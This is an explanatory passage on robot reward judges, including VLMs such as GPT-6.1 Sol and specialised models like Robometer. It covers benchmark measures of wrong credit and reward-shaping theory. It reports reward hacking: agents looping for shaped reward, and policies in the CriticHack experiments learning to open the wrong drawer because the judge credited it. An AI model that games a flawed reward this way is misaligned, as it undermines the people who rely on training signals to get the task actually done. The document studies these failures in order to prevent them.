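| 10 real falls | 6 | 4 |

The judge reported 11 falls, of which 4 were real, so its precision for falls is 4/11, or 36 percent. It found 4 of the 10 real falls, so its recall is 40 percent. The F1 score, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), is high only when both precision and recall are high. It is 0.38 for falls and 0.93 for rises, and the average of the two, called Macro-F1, is 0.65. The judge's wrong credits are the six real falls it labeled as rises.

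A program that always answers "rising" gets 90 of the 100 steps right, while this judge gets 87, but the program approves every wrong change. Its F1 score is 0.95 for rises and 0 for falls, so its Macro-F1 is 0.47.

RRM-Bench-1K has almost the same proportions, with 90.2 percent of its steps rising. Always answering "rising" would therefore be right more often than any of the 27 judges, the best of which reached 86.5 percent. Even on Macro-F1, which gives falls equal weight, the program beat 9 of the 18 specialised judges that Liang and colleagues tested with a single camera. Overall accuracy is thus a poor measure of wrong credit unless the falls are reported separately.

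GPT-6.1 Sol had the best single-camera Macro-F1, 0.632, when comparing two images. That is slightly below the invented judge's score in the table. Claude Opus 5.5 reached 0.624 when it saw the whole sequence. The best specialised judge, VLAC-Cut, was trained on failures and recoveries as well as other examples, and scored 0.596.

The change judge VLAC scored 0.35 to 0.37, depending on its size, which was worse than the constant answer. The smallest version of Robo-Dopamine also did worse, at 0.38, but it was tested at a disadvantage because the same view filled all three camera slots and the goal picture was blank. With the other cameras added, a newer version with 4 billion parameters recognised 57 percent of the falls. Only 22 percent of the falls it reported were real, so it also withheld credit from many good steps.

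### Two images or the whole sequence

Liang and colleagues queried each VLM in two formats. In the pair format, the VLM acted as a change judge. It received two images taken a second apart and answered whether the later one was closer to completing the task or further from it. In the sequence format, the VLM acted as a state judge. It received all the images of a video in order and gave each a completion score from 0 to 100, and the difference between successive scores gave the direction of change.

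| Model and format | Rises recognised | Falls recognised | Falls called rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol, pair | 92% | 36% | 64% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, sequence | 60% | 24% | about 18% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, pair | 90% | 38% | 62% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, sequence | 72% | 20% | about 28% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, pair | 90% | 33% | 67% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, sequence | 85% | 24% | about 43% |

The last column is the rate of wrong credit on falls. In the pair format, this is the share of falls the model missed, because the model had to choose one of two directions. In the sequence format, the model can also miss a fall by leaving the score unchanged, so the figures in the table are calculated from the reported precision and recall for rises.

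By this measure, the best VLMs approved nearly two thirds of the wrong changes when they compared two images, and far fewer when they saw the whole sequence. The sequence format looks worse on recall alone, because models recognised fewer falls with it. But they often left the score unchanged (on 16 to 61 percent of all steps, depending on the model), which gives the robot neither reward nor penalty. When GPT-6.1 Sol reported a fall, it was right 74 percent of the time in the sequence format and 33 percent in the pair format.

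Part of this difference comes from the test's rules. The pair format didn't allow the answer "unchanged", so an unsure model had to approve or reject the step. The sequence format also let models see later images. A judge that rewards each step as it happens doesn't have those images, so the lower rates of wrong credit may not apply to it.

Recognising more falls doesn't necessarily make a judge better. In the pair format, the smaller models GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 each recognised about 46 percent of the falls, more than GPT-6.1 Sol did. But they also mistook real rises for falls, Luna in 36 percent of cases and Haiku in 30 percent.

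Specialised state judges made the same mistake. Robometer classified 74 percent of the falls as rises, VLAC-Cut 72 percent, and Flora-Rewarder, which grades partial outcomes, 52 percent.

About half of the falls, 863 of 1,702, depend on a labelling rule. The program gives temporary credit while the robot attempts something and withdraws it if the attempt fails. A judge that never credited the attempt would have no reason to lower its score afterwards, but the test would still count a missed fall. The cause of the loss is more informative for the other falls.

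### Drops and wrong destinations

A judge that reports falls at random on 30 percent of all steps will correctly report about 30 percent of the actual falls by chance. Liang and colleagues therefore compared how often a judge recognised falls with a particular cause to how often it reported a fall across all steps.

Drops and failed releases accounted for 704 falls, and after them every VLM reported a fall more often than usual, by 10 to 36 percentage points. Placements at a wrong destination accounted for 54, and after them no VLM exceeded its usual rate by more than 4 points. In the pair format, VLMs recognised 4 to 35 percent of these wrong placements and approved the rest. In the sequence format, they recognised at most 6 percent.

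In one video, the robot put a product into the wrong basket. The reference score returned to zero, but the score from Claude Opus 5.5 kept rising until it reached full progress.

Specialised judges did somewhat better. Robometer and the smaller version of VLAC exceeded their usual rates by 19 points after wrong placements, but no specialised judge recognised more than half of these errors. The exact percentages are uncertain because there were only 54 wrong placements, though the contrast with drops appeared in every VLM.

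The judges responded more clearly to lost achievements, although the 66 cases came from only seven executions. Robometer recognised 55 percent of them and the 8-billion-parameter version of Robo-Dopamine 2.0 recognised 68 percent, compared with 15 percent for VLAC-Cut and none for RoboReward.

The suites show a similar pattern. These are the F1 scores for falls:

| Judge | Action–Effect | Semantic/Ordered Constraint | Persistence/Reversal | Visibility |
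|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol, sequence | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.44 | 0.29 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, sequence | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.24 |
| VLAC-Cut | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.21 |
| Robo-Dopamine 2.0, 4B | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| Robometer | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

F1 depends on how common falls are in each suite, so it is safer to compare judges within a column than across columns. VLAC-Cut scored highest on broken constraints, although the two VLMs beat it on every other suite. On broken constraints, 19 of the 26 judges with results for every suite had a lower Macro-F1 than a judge that always answers "rising".

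A judge can miss most falls and still give failed attempts a low final score. Liang and colleagues counted how many of 34 failed executions from the Action–Effect and Semantic/Ordered Constraint suites ended with a score typical of a completed one. Robometer gave such a score to 9 percent of them, and GPT-6.1 Sol in the sequence format to 6 percent. VLAC-Cut, the specialised judge with the best F1 score for falls, gave one to 50 percent, and the larger version of VLAC to 72 percent. A team that only needs to sort finished attempts can therefore use a judge that would be unreliable for rewarding each step.

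Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) measured mistakes about the object itself in another benchmark, *RoboValue*. They paired unchanged recordings of successful executions with both the original instruction and an altered one, for example one that named a different object. They then compared how much progress each judge reported from beginning to end under the two instructions. A judge that checks the object should report more progress under the correct instruction.

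GPT-6.1 Sol failed to do so in 39 percent of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 32 percent. The 8-billion-parameter version of Robo-Dopamine 2.0 failed in 91 percent, mostly because it reported exactly the same progress whichever object the instruction named. It also received a demonstration of the original task, and Liu, Du and colleagues suggest that it relied on the demonstration more than on the instruction. Flora-Rewarder did best, failing in 19 percent, which agrees with the results for wrong destinations.

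### When the view shows nothing of the task

In 22 of the RRM-Bench-1K videos, the camera showed nothing that would let a judge assess the task. On the 194 steps in these videos, six of the seven VLMs still reported progress 55 to 99 percent of the time when they compared two images.

Some models answered "rising" for almost every pair. The format required an answer, but a model without a preference would have answered "rising" about half the time. These models may have assumed that robots usually make progress, or they may have preferred the second image, which always showed the later moment. The test doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

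In the sequence format, the VLMs kept their scores almost constant and reported progress on at most 7 percent of the steps where the task was changing out of view. The benchmark counted this as an error, although it was a sensible and more cautious response to missing evidence.

Specialised judges can also report progress that isn't visible in their input. Flora-Rewarder, VLAC-Cut and SOLE-R1 did so on 60 to 66 percent of the steps, although none was comparing isolated pairs.

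Adding cameras helped the strongest VLM in the pair format. On 205 clips with three synchronised views, GPT-6.1 Sol's Macro-F1 rose from 0.635 with the main camera to 0.727 with all three, and its F1 score for falls rose from 0.35 to 0.51. With all three views, it also beat a majority vote over its three single-view answers, so it must have combined information from the views. In the sequence format, the majority vote did better than showing the model all three views together.

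### Why a clock gets a perfect score

Many papers on robot judges report a different measure, value-order correlation (VOC), which is how well a judge's scores follow the order of the frames. A VOC of 1 means perfect agreement, and −1 means the reverse order. *TOPReward* (2026) describes VOC as standard practice.

Wang, Niu and colleagues point out that VOC, the rank correlation between a judge's scores and the frame order, can penalise a judge for correctly lowering its score after a mistake. Suppose a robot carries a cup, drops it after the third frame and then begins to recover. A perfect judge would give the five frames scores of 20, 40, 60, 10 and 30, which have a correlation of −0.1 with the frame order. A judge that ignored the images and gave 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 would get a correlation of 1.

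Researchers usually avoid this problem by calculating VOC only on successful executions. But those contain few wrong changes, so a judge has few chances to approve one. A high VOC then shows that the judge gives later frames higher scores, which would also be true of scores based only on elapsed time.

Liang and colleagues included a clock as a control. It had a VOC of 1.000, higher than any judge, but recognised no falls. RoboReward had a VOC of 0.807 but the lowest F1 score for falls of any specialised judge, at 0.07. The correlation between VOC and the F1 score for falls was only 0.38 among the 18 specialised judges tested with a single camera, but 0.71 among the seven VLMs. VOC can therefore carry some information about a judge's general ability, but it doesn't measure how often a particular judge gives wrong credit.

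*FLORA* (2026), which introduced Flora-Rewarder, reports VOC scores of 0.989 and 0.996 but acknowledges that VOC only measures order in successful episodes and doesn't establish that the model can detect failures.

Liu, Du and colleagues developed a variant of VOC that a clock can't pass. They play a successful video forward and then backward, so a good judge's scores should rise and then fall. A clock's scores would keep rising, earning 1 on the first half and -1 on the second, for an average of 0. The largest version of TOPReward fell from 0.94 on ordinary VOC to 0.25 on this test, while GPT-6.1 Sol fell only from 0.99 to 0.96.

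The same benchmark also contains recordings that, unlike the reversed videos, show real failures. In these, a person steered the robot into an error and then corrected it, failed to correct it, or carried on without trying to correct it. GPT-6.1 Sol's scores moved in the right direction at every stage in only 33 percent of these recordings, and the best judge's scores did so in 39 percent. Many judges raised their scores when the robot began a correction but didn't lower them when the correction failed.

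### Why other tests give different scores

Judges can look much better on other benchmarks. *PRM-as-a-Judge* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduced RoboPulse, a set of 1,800 image pairs for which judges have to decide whether the second image shows progress or regression. Robo-Dopamine answered 83 percent correctly, VLAC 71 percent, Gemini 3 Pro Preview 66 percent and GPT-5.2 53 percent.

RoboPulse contains equal numbers of progressions and regressions, so a judge that always gives the same answer scores only 50 percent. Its pairs are also unusually clear, because Ji and colleagues used only phases in which progress moved steadily in one direction and removed intervals with negligible, fluctuating or ambiguous changes. The VLMs still did worse on smaller changes. On the smallest, Gemini's accuracy fell to 54 percent and GPT-5.2's to 47 percent, both close to chance, while Robo-Dopamine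 still reached 80 percent.

Its successor, RoboPulse++, labels whole intervals instead of single pairs. For *A Toolkit for Robot Process Assessment* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026), annotators marked 2,244 rising and falling intervals in 700 recordings. Robo-Dopamine reached a Macro-F1 of 0.77, recognising 92 percent of the rises and 50 percent of the falls. The general-purpose VLMs, all older than those in RRM-Bench-1K, recognised at most 29 percent of the falls. As in RRM-Bench-1K, when they were shown the whole sequence, a larger share of the falls they reported were real, but they recognised fewer of the actual falls.

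Averaging a judge's recall for rises and for falls gives the accuracy we would expect if both were equally common, which makes the three benchmarks easier to compare. For Robo-Dopamine, this figure is 83 percent on RoboPulse, 71 percent on RoboPulse++, and 54 percent on RRM-Bench-1K for the smallest version with several cameras. The versions and inputs differ, but the gap is large, and the share of falls in each test can't explain it.

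The way the tests select and score cases is a more likely explanation than the choice of robots, since nearly half of the intervals in RoboPulse++ also come from RoboChallenge. Liu, Shen and colleagues smooth each judge's continuous output over five frames and leave out the first and last two moments of every interval, where the direction is hardest to see. Liang and colleagues do neither, so brief and borderline changes count in full.

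A judge's error rate also depends on the test and the kind of regression. In RoboPulse++ cases where the right answer depends on what happened earlier, such as an intermediate step that the robot later undoes, Robo-Dopamine recognised 41 percent of the regressions and Robometer 90 percent. Robometer sees a longer sequence, while Robo-Dopamine compares two moments. But Robometer recognised only 26 percent of all the regressions in RRM-Bench-1K.

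Training a policy also changes the mix of cases a judge scores. The policies in these recordings weren't trained to earn rewards from the judges that later scored them, so the recordings contain the mistakes those policies happened to make. If a judge wrongly scores one arm pose that appears in 1 of every 1,000 recorded steps, the error would hardly affect its benchmark score, but a policy could learn to return to that pose in every attempt. The measured rates show that wrong credit is common enough for a policy to encounter, but not which errors the policy will learn to exploit.

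## How do wrongly rewarded steps add up?

Error rates treat each step separately, but a policy learns to maximise the sum of its rewards over a whole attempt. A judge's mistakes can cancel or add up in that sum, depending on how its answers about different steps relate to one another.

### Errors that cancel and errors that stay

Suppose a judge gives every state a potential Φ(s) and pays the difference for each step. Leaving discounting aside for now, an attempt of T steps earns

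[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_T₋₁)] = Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

When the changes in Φ are added up, the value for every intermediate state is added once and subtracted once, so the total depends only on the first and last states. For example, a gripper might start to the left of the cup, where Φ is 0.1, and move to a point 20 centimetres in front of it, where the judge wrongly identifies a near-grasp and Φ is 0.7. The robot receives a reward of 0.6 without making real progress. It loses the 0.6 when the gripper moves back, so repeating the round trip earns no net reward.

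But if the attempt ends in front of the cup, the robot keeps the whole 0.6. The total reward is the true progress over the attempt plus e(s_T) − e(s₀), where e(s) is the amount by which the judge underestimates the remaining distance from state s. The errors at the states in between cancel. Consistent judgments therefore prevent the robot from accumulating reward by going back and forth, but not from keeping unearned reward by stopping in a look-alike state.

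No other kind of step reward has this protection. *ViStep-RL* (2026), which concerns visual agents that work through long tasks, proves this for any reward F(a, b) that depends on the progress score before a step, a, and the score after it, b. Assume that every loop pays zero in total. Staying at 0 is a loop, so F(0, 0) = 0. Now write h(x) for F(0, x), the payment for going from 0 to x. The loop from 0 to x and back pays zero, so F(x, 0) = −h(x). The loop from 0 to a to b and back to 0 then gives h(a) + F(a, b) − h(b) = 0, and therefore

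F(a, b) = h(b) − h(a).

The same argument works with pictures in place of scores. If a change judge's answers aren't differences of a single score, the answers around some loop of pictures must add up to something other than zero. If that total is positive, a policy can gain reward by repeating the loop.

Even perfectly accurate answers can fail this test. In Robo-Dopamine, Tan and colleagues measure a forward hop as a share of the distance left and a backward hop as a share of the distance covered. Going from a progress of 0.6 to 0.8 is therefore a hop of +0.5, and going back is a hop of −0.25. If the robot received the hops themselves as reward, each of these round trips would add 0.25 to its total. A round trip below the halfway point would reduce the total. Tan and colleagues avoid this problem by converting the hops into total progress before they compute the reward.

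VLAC's output goes directly to the robot, and its training labels have a related inconsistency. The labels for the same movement add up to more when it is split into more steps. In a 100-frame recording, the label for the movement from frame 40 to frame 70 is 30/60, or 0.5. With a stop at frame 55, the two labels are 15/60 and 15/45, which add up to 0.58.

### When a round trip pays

The simplest inconsistent judge gives a reward of +1 when the gripper approaches the cup and 0 when it retreats. Each round trip then earns +1, so a robot that keeps making round trips without ever grasping anything can earn more than one that finishes the task.

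*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) quotes a 1998 report of such a loop by Randløv and Alstrøm, who trained a simulated cyclist to ride to a goal. They rewarded riding toward the goal but didn't punish riding away from it. The cyclist rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, earning reward on the half of each circle that brought it closer to the goal.

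Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, tested the same mistake under controlled conditions. Their agent had to cross a small grid world through a single opening, in a wall in one task and in a line of lava in the other. The potential Φ was minus the straight-line distance to the goal, scaled to −1 at the start. One group of agents received a reward only for gains,

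max(0, Φ(s′) − Φ(s)).

Around any loop, the total gains and losses in Φ are equal. A reward that leaves out the losses gives the sum of the gains, which is positive unless Φ stays constant all the way round. Stepping back and forth between two neighbouring squares took six actions, including the turns, and gave a reward of up to 0.118. Repeating this loop forever gives a total discounted reward of about 2.0 with a discount factor γ of 0.99, while reaching the goal gave at most 1.

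None of the 20 agents trained this way learned either task, and in tests they looped in almost every attempt. Other agents received the same distance signal in a form that also penalized lost progress, and they reached the goal in 97 percent of the final tests of the wall task. The program computed all distances from a map, so misperception did not contribute to the failure.

Current change judges detect some retreats but reward far too many. In the pair format of the tests by Liang and colleagues, GPT-6.1 Sol correctly labelled 92 percent of the rises but mislabelled 64 percent of the falls as rises. Suppose a robot receives +1 for every "closer" and −1 for every "further away". A real step forward would earn 0.92 − 0.08 = 0.84 on average and a real step back would earn 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28, so a round trip would earn 1.12. This assumes that the benchmark's average rates apply to the steps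 of the loop. A policy might find a loop on which the judge does worse, or the judge might be accurate about most retreats the robot can make.

### An agent that kept coming back

A loop can also arise when a reward covers only part of the space. Yadav, Majumdar and colleagues (2023), in *OVRL-v2*, trained simulated agents to find the place in a building where a given photo had been taken. They began with a reward from earlier work, which paid for getting closer, for stopping within 1 metre of the goal, and for facing the goal when stopping. It also paid for turning toward the goal, but only within that radius:

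[d_t < r_g] × (θ_{t−1} − θ_t).

Here d_t is the distance to the goal at step t, r_g is the radius of 1 metre, and θ_t is the angle in radians by which the agent is turned away from the goal. The bracket equals 1 inside the radius and 0 outside.

The agent learned to enter the radius facing away from the goal, turn toward it, leave, turn away again outside without an angle penalty, and re-enter. Each visit earned the difference between the angle on the way in and the angle on the way out. If the agent enters at 120 degrees and leaves at 30, it earns π/2, or about 1.57. The distance part of the reward cancels over the loop, and each step subtracts only 0.01. Ignoring discounting, seven of these visits earn more than the 10 points for stopping in the right place and facing the right way. An attempt could last 1,000 steps.

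Yadav and colleagues closed the loop by giving the angle a value outside the radius as well. Their new angle θ̂ equals θ inside and π outside, as if the agent always faced directly away from the goal while it was outside. The reward for turning becomes

θ̂_{t−1} − θ̂_t.

An agent that enters and turns to 30 degrees has earned 5π/6 in total, or about 2.6. When it leaves, θ̂ jumps back to π and the agent loses that amount.

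With the old reward, the agent's training reward rose sharply after about 300 million steps while its success rate in unfamiliar buildings fell. The new reward raised the best success rate from 76.5 to 82.0 percent. A score that also counts route efficiency rose from 44.1 to 58.7. These figures come from each agent's best point in training, so they understate the damage the old reward had done by the end.

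In a smaller agent with a different vision network, the correction barely changed the success rate (60.6 percent before and 59.9 after), though routes became more efficient. Yadav and colleagues suspect that earlier researchers missed the loop because it becomes apparent only when training is large enough. A short trial can therefore miss a flaw in the reward that causes failure in a longer one.

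The simulator supplied exact distances and angles, so there was no state judge or change judge. But a change judge would create the same gap if it rewarded turning toward a visible target and gave "no change" whenever the target was out of view. The agent could then look away without penalty and earn a reward each time it looked back.

### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell worked out in 1999 how to add step rewards to a task without creating such loops. As Klassen sets out their result, the starting point is a true reward R, for instance 1 when the cup really is on the shelf and 0 otherwise. The programmer chooses any potential Φ and adds

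F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for each step. Every policy that is best for R + F is then also best for R, and the reverse. Φ may be badly wrong without changing this.

The proof rests on the same cancellation as before, now with discounting. A reward t steps into the attempt counts γᵗ times its value, so the shaping at that step contributes γᵗ⁺¹Φ(s_{t+1}) − γᵗΦ(s_t). The next step subtracts the first of these terms again. Over the attempt, this leaves

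γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

If Φ is zero in every state that ends an attempt, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The policy doesn't affect the starting state, so shaping adds the same constant to every policy's total and can't change which one is best.

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that single steps around a loop can still earn a positive reward. With γ = 0.99, moving from Φ = 0.5 to 0.8 earns 0.292. Moving back earns −0.305, or −0.302 after one step of discounting, so the round trip totals about −0.01. According to the same paper, no other form of step reward is guaranteed to preserve the best policies without further knowledge of the task.

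The rule that sets the potential to zero at the end of an attempt removes the advantage of a look-alike ending. If the robot stops in a false grasp with Φ = 0.9, the last step takes the 0.9 back. But the rule also removes partial credit that a designer may want. *Tev* (2026), which trains agents on long tasks, deliberately keeps the final potential. In one set, all 192 attempts failed, so a reward for success alone gave the agents nothing to learn from. With a weight λ on the potential, an attempt earns its reward for success plus λΦ(s_T), so failed attempts that made more progress score higher. The paper justifies this on the grounds that its Φ measures progress exactly. A visual judge can't do that, so keeping its final potential would reward look-alike endings.

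Even when shaping preserves the best policy, an agent can still learn it slowly or behave unsafely during training. In the lava task, Khabibullaev and Dandekar used negative potentials that rose toward zero at the goal. Because every end state had a potential of zero, stepping into lava also raised the potential, and it was rewarded more than the best step toward the goal. Early in training, 53 percent of attempts ended in lava with the straight-line potential, compared with 23 percent without shaping. Over a whole attempt, dying earned no more shaping reward than reaching the goal, so lava was never the best choice, but the agents had to learn that.

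The quality of Φ also affected learning. With the straight-line potential, agents learned the lava task no faster than without shaping. With the length of the shortest path as the potential, they learned faster and reached the goal in 93 percent of the final tests, compared with 76 percent without shaping. But even with this accurate potential, three of the ten runs got stuck in loops and never learned the wall task when the agent's view was smaller, although all ten runs without shaping learned it. The cause is unknown.

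### When the judge is the only reward

The guarantee relates R + F to R, so it is useful only if R is right. If the judge's scores supply the whole reward, there is no true reward for shaping to preserve. Suppose R is zero everywhere. If the final potential is set to zero, every policy from a given start earns the same total, −Φ(s₀), so the reward doesn't favor any policy. If the final potential is kept, the robot learns to finish wherever the judge's score is highest.

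Nie and colleagues meet the condition for the guarantee because they add shaping to a separate environment reward and set the potential to zero in the states that end an attempt. If their judge wrongly approves a step, the robot may learn more slowly, but the error can't make a false finish worth more than a real one, as long as the environment's reward is correct. This helps explain why the policies that Müller and Kudenko trained with poor VLM labels still learned their tasks.

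Tan and colleagues state a similar guarantee for Robo-Dopamine. The mathematics holds, but on their real robots the same judge awards R as a bonus. If a look-alike state reaches the judge's threshold of 0.95, R itself is wrong, and shaping preserves the policy that is best for that wrong reward.

### Testing the "semantic trap"

Tan and colleagues chose potential-based shaping because they wanted to avoid what they call a semantic trap. They consider a simpler reward, the plain difference Φ(s′) − Φ(s), and a robot that discounts later rewards. The factor γ before Φ(s′) is missing, so the terms no longer cancel completely. On arrival in a state at step t, the robot gains Φ(s_t) with weight γᵗ⁻¹. On leaving, it loses Φ(s_t) with the slightly smaller weight γᵗ. A fraction of (1 − γ)γᵗ⁻¹ remains, and if the attempt goes on for ever, the total is

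−Φ(s₀) + (1 − γ) × [Φ(s₁) + γΦ(s₂) + γ²Φ(s₃) + …].

Apart from the constant at the front, this is an average of the progress at every step, weighted toward earlier steps. Tan and colleagues conclude that the robot will quickly reach a state with high progress and stay there instead of completing the task.

The formula is correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow in general. Take γ = 0.99 and a robot whose progress is zero until step 10, when it jumps to 0.9. If it stays there, it earns 0.9 × 0.99⁹ ≈ 0.82. If it completes the task at step 40, it earns a further 0.1 × 0.99³⁹ ≈ 0.07, for a total of 0.89. Completing the task is better because the average counts a finished task as 1 and an unfinished one as 0.9. Ending the attempt on completion doesn't change the total, because the final term in the finite version of the formula equals the value of staying at 1 forever.

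The reward becomes a trap when the robot has to lose progress before it can finish. Suppose it has jammed a peg at an angle and must pull it out before inserting it again. Its progress falls to 0.3 at step 11 and reaches 1.0 at step 40. The drop subtracts 0.6 × 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.54 from the total reward and the later gain adds 0.7 × 0.99³⁹ ≈ 0.47, which leaves 0.75. Because the loss is larger than the later gain, the robot now gets more reward by leaving the peg jammed.

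The robot gives up 0.6 immediately and regains 0.7 later, so without discounting the full recovery would be worth more than the drop. Discounting makes the recovery worth less than the drop if the recovery takes more than 15 steps, and in this example it takes 29.

The potential-based form with a correct completion bonus removes the problem. The table compares the totals, with the final potential set to zero:

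| What the robot does | Plain differences | Potential-based shaping and a correct bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 0.9 from step 10 | 0.82 | 0 |
| Goes on to complete the task at step 40 | 0.89 | 0.68 |
| Falls to 0.3 at step 11, then completes the task at step 40 | 0.75 | 0.68 |

With potential-based shaping, the agent loses 0.009 for each step it stays at a score of 0.9, which over time cancels the reward for getting there. The setback no longer matters, because both routes to completion take equally long. But if the judge wrongly gave the jammed peg a score of 0.95 at step 10, the bonus would arrive then and be worth 0.99⁹ ≈ 0.91, more than the 0.68 for real completion.

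Tan and colleagues also found evidence of stagnation in tests on three real-world tasks. Replacing the potential-based form lowered the average success rate from 85.0 to 41.3 percent, and the robots settled in states that were nearly good enough. Several of the eight tasks in the study involve fitting parts together, where robots often have to back off and try again, so the reward lost in setbacks is a plausible cause. Errors in the judge's scores could also have contributed, and the tests don't separate the two causes.

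Rewarding a robot with the progress score itself at every step, instead of the change in score, gives it a much stronger incentive to leave the task unfinished. A robot that stays at 0.9 from step 10 onward receives a total reward of about 82, while one that completes the task at step 40, which ends the attempt, receives about 22. *ViStep-RL* shows that this incentive grows with the length of the attempt. Schroeder and colleagues used this kind of reward when they trained policies with GPT-5 and Gemini as judges.

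### Chaining small steps

A change judge doesn't give a total for a state, so a system that needs one has to build it from pairwise judgments. If the judge overrates each step by 0.02, the errors add 0.6 to the total over thirty steps. Adding up raw gains can also push estimated progress above 1 or below 0, where it has no meaning.

Robo-Dopamine's hops prevent this. If the current total is Φ and the judge returns a hop H between −1 and 1, the new total is

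Φ + H(1 − Φ) when H is positive or zero, and Φ + HΦ when H is negative.

Both formulas keep the total between 0 and 1, because a hop covers at most the whole distance from the current total to 0 or 1.

The total can still be wrong anywhere within that range. The judge described earlier approves each approach and ignores each retreat. If each approval is a hop of +0.2, the total is 0.2 after one round trip, 0.36 after two, and 0.956 after 14. The robot is back where it started, but the estimate has passed the completion threshold of 0.95. When the rewards computed from this total are summed, the intermediate totals still cancel, because each step adds the new total and subtracts the old one. But the total now depends on the robot's history as well as its state, so it can differ when the robot returns to the same place.

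Errors that are equally likely to be positive or negative don't average out either. Suppose nothing is happening, true progress is 0.1, and the judge returns +0.1 or −0.1 with equal probability. The positive hop adds 0.09 and the negative one removes only 0.01, an average gain of 0.04 per step. Above 0.5 the drift reverses, so a chain of such errors tends toward the middle of the scale, whatever the robot has achieved.

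Averaging the chained estimate with the direct comparisons against the start and the goal limits this drift. In Tan and colleagues' equations, the next hop starts from this average, so the direct comparisons correct the chain at every step. If both comparisons correctly show zero progress while the judge keeps returning false hops of +0.05, the estimate settles at about 0.02. Without the correction, it would pass 0.95 after 59 steps. Tan and colleagues also offer an optional check that reduces updates when the two direct comparisons disagree.

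In the same three-task tests, policies trained with the chained estimate alone succeeded 70.0 percent of the time, compared with 65.7 percent for the direct comparison with the start alone and 62.5 percent for the direct comparison with the goal alone. The chained estimate was thus the most useful single estimate despite its drift, but averaging all three raised success to 85.0 percent. *RoboBrain 2.5* (2026) uses the same chaining and averaging.

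Averaging helps limit drift because the direct comparisons don't carry over the chain's past mistakes. It doesn't help when all the estimates are wrong about the same picture. If a false grasp looks so much like the goal that both direct comparisons put progress at 0.96, the average rises from 0 to above 0.95 within five steps, even if the judge reports no change between any two of those steps.

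## What does a policy learn from a judge that credits the wrong object?

If a judge credits the reach, the grasp and the placement without checking the object, the total can be as high for the wrong object as for the right one. To test what a policy then learns, Luo and colleagues trained robot policies on the scores of existing judges in the CriticHack experiments. They counted what the robots did using the simulator's record of every object's position. The judges were state judges that scored whole executions, so applying the results to change judges requires an extra argument, given below.

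In the drawer task, a simulated arm has to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 millimetres. The upper drawer is already partly open. In a wrong-object failure, the arm opens the upper drawer more than 20 millimetres further but does not open the middle one far enough. In the stacking task, the arm has to put a bright red cube on a wooden block, and in a wrong-object failure it puts a decoy cube there instead. The decoy is either blue or nearly the same red as the correct cube. All remaining failures are classed as "other", and in most of them the arm achieves very little.

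The policies started with some skill learned from demonstrations. In the main experiments, Robometer received the instruction and eight frames from each execution, and its estimated probability of success at the last frame was the only reward. One training run used 5,040 executions. For the drawer task, a control had the same starting policy, training method and budget, but its reward was how far the middle drawer had actually opened, as a share of the required 54 millimetres.

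### Success and wrong-object failures rise together

Luo and colleagues tested the drawer policies from 512 fixed random seeds. The table gives the starting rates and the changes after training, in percentage points:

| | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.2% | 14.1% |
| Change with Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| Change with RoboReward | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Change with true completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |

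Both rates rose in all five Robometer runs. Wrong-object failures rose 9.2 points (±3.8) more in these runs than in the five runs rewarded for true completion. With three more runs for each reward, the difference was 8.3 points. Only the reward differed between the two groups, so Robometer's scores caused the additional failures.

The success rate doesn't show the whole problem, because an execution that opens both drawers counts as a success. Over all eight Robometer runs, success rose by 10.0 points, and about half of that rise came from executions that also opened the upper drawer by more than 20 millimetres. With true completion, such executions made up only about a quarter of the rise.

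Luo and colleagues also trained a second starting policy, which had already learned from both judges, on a different drawer layout. Training with Robometer raised its success rate by 8.4 points and its rate of wrong-object failures by 3.8 points. The researchers compared executions from the same seeds before and after training. Across five runs, 302 other failures became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures. Only 45 successes became wrong-object failures, while 50 wrong-object failures became successes. The increases in both outcomes therefore came from attempts that had previously achieved little, rather than from successes turning into wrong-object failures.

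The learned mistake also carried over from simulation to a physical robot. Luo and colleagues built a matching cabinet and ran the simulation-trained policies on it without further training, for 120 trials per condition. The starting policy had wrong-object failures in 8.3 percent of trials and succeeded in 10.8 percent. After training with Robometer, those rates were 24.2 and 17.5 percent, and after training with true completion they were 10.0 and 20.0 percent. The experiment didn't test what would happen if the robot trained on real images.

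### Why the usual checks passed

A team would normally check that the judge separates successes from failures and that success rises during training. Robometer passed both checks.

The usual measure of how well a judge separates successes from failures is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. A perfect judge gets 1, and random guessing gets 0.5. On the starting policy's executions, Robometer's AUROC was 0.850 for successes against all failures, but only 0.539 for successes against wrong-object failures.

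Both figures can be true because wrong-object failures were a minority. Of the 424 failures, 72 were wrong-object failures and 352 were other failures, which Robometer separated from successes with an AUROC of 0.914. The overall figure is the weighted average:

(72/424) × 0.539 + (352/424) × 0.914 ≈ 0.850.

Even if every wrong-object failure had scored higher than every success, the overall AUROC would still have been about 0.76. With the second starting policy, Robometer did rank wrong-object failures above successes more often than not. Across all 20,992 executions in that experiment, the AUROC for successes against wrong-object failures was 0.372, but the overall AUROC was 0.813.

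Some evidence supports trusting a judge's overall accuracy. In simulated tasks, Lee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between a judge's accuracy on held-out recordings and the success of policies trained with it. CriticHack is consistent with this, since Robometer raised the success rate. But a success rate doesn't measure what the robot does in failed attempts.

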